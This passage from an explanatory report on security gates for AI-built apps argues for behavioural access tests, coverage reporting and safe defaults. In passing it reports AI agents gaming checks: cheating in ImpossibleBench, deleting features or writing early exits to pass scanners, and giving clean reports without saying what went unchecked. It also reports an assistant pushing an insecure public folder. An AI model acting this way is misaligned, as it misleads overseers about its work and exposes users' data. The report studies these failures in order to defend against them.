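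Giving an AI model more specific instructions can also help it find many more flaws. When Duarte and colleagues gave a model the source code of the projects with the 30 access-control flaws and asked it to look for problems, it found three of them. Their own system had the same model list every route (an address and action that the app accepts), work out what each one should guarantee, and look for a request that would break the guarantee. This found 19 of the 30, and for 17 of those the system correctly stopped reporting the flaw once the developers had fixed it. The system reads code without running it, so its findings still need testing, and another AI model confirmed only 51% of them.

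### Reporting what the gate did not test

The undirected agent was allowed 200 steps on each project but used 59 on average. In 24 of the 30 runs, it stopped because it decided it had finished. The typical project had 220 routes, and the agent left no record of which ones it had not read, so a person who received a clean report could not have known how little it covered.

A gate should therefore report its coverage along with its result. For the notes app, it should list the tables, kinds of visitor and actions that the validator tried, and state what the validator did not test, such as file downloads. If the AI provider's safeguards blocked a test, or CryptoGuard skipped an app's code, the gate should report "not tested", never a pass.

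The coverage list itself can have gaps. Duarte and colleagues' system failed to list the vulnerable route for three of the 30 flaws, so no later step could find those flaws. An operator can catch some of these gaps by comparing the list with the addresses that real visitors have requested, which the server's logs usually record. Similarly, Lovable has a dashboard that shows business customers which of their projects have never had a security check.

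### Making the unsafe state hard to create

The platform can avoid some of this testing by preventing the dangerous state. If row-level security is on for every new table, including those that a program creates, a developer who forgets about security gets a locked table instead of an open one. An open table may go unnoticed until a stranger reads it, but a locked one stops the app from working, so someone will notice within minutes.

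A developer may open a locked table with a rule that lets everyone in, so a good default also includes a safe access rule. When an app needs a table of notes, the platform could add an owner column and a rule that lets only the owner use each row. A developer who wants public notes would then have to change that rule deliberately. *The VibeSec Reckoning* (Koul, Moss and colleagues, 2026) recommends templates with logins, private storage and password handling already set up, so that people have less reason to take shortcuts under a deadline.

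The same idea applies to packages, as in SLSA's rule that one build must not be able to tamper with another. But defaults can't cover every case. For example, an app that lets colleagues share some notes needs its own rules, which its developers have to test.

### Objections to behavioural tests

A behavioural test is also a proxy, because it tries a few actions on one day with a few accounts, while the property covers every action that anyone might take. People can optimise for it too, by protecting the records that the validator usually requests and leaving others open. Still, an owner can pass a presence check with a rule that protects nothing, whereas the app passes the matrix only if it refuses Ben at least once while still serving Alice. If the accounts and notes change with every run, real protection is probably the easiest way to achieve that.

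The work involved is a more serious objection for small platforms. Somebody has to create test accounts, copy the app and keep the tests up to date. Tests that insert and delete records can damage a live service, and Lin and colleagues had a person watch every agent throughout their study. A platform can limit this work by running a small matrix automatically before each publication and saving long attacks for a random sample of apps and for apps with sensitive data.

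The matrix also needs the owner's intent. Duarte and colleagues' system infers the intent from the rest of the code, which works only if most of the code is right. Lovable could instead ask the owner directly. The owner may answer wrongly, but then at least the mistake is on record in words the owner understands.

Quick checks are still useful. A scan of the settings takes seconds, needs no accounts and can find every table with row-level security turned off. In Duarte and colleagues' tests on injection flaws in Java, CodeQL did better than their own AI system. Such checks are most useful for rejecting software. If a table that should be private has row-level security off, the platform can block publication immediately and skip the longer test. It still has to run the longer test when the settings look fine.

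Koul and colleagues, who work at the software consultancy Thoughtworks, stopped relying on instructions to make an AI agent write secure apps. While their team was building a video tool, an AI assistant recommended making a storage folder public. When they objected, it replied that every company did this, and it offered a private alternative only after they firmly refused. They conclude that a rule that must always hold needs an automatic check that blocks any software that breaks it, because an agent can misunderstand or ignore an instruction.

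Their evidence is two incidents in one team, but the cheating in ImpossibleBench, which went against clear instructions, supports their conclusion. Instructions are still worth giving, but they can't be the only safeguard.

Koul and colleagues also want the agent to keep correcting its code until the code passes the scanner. In similar loops, PromSec deleted working features and patching agents wrote early exits. A platform can keep the loop, which repairs many real flaws, if the final decision depends on a different test. The agent would see the scanner's findings and could work on them without limit. The validator would then run once on the finished app, using accounts and notes the agent has never seen. The app would go online only if Ben is refused and Alice can still read her notes.
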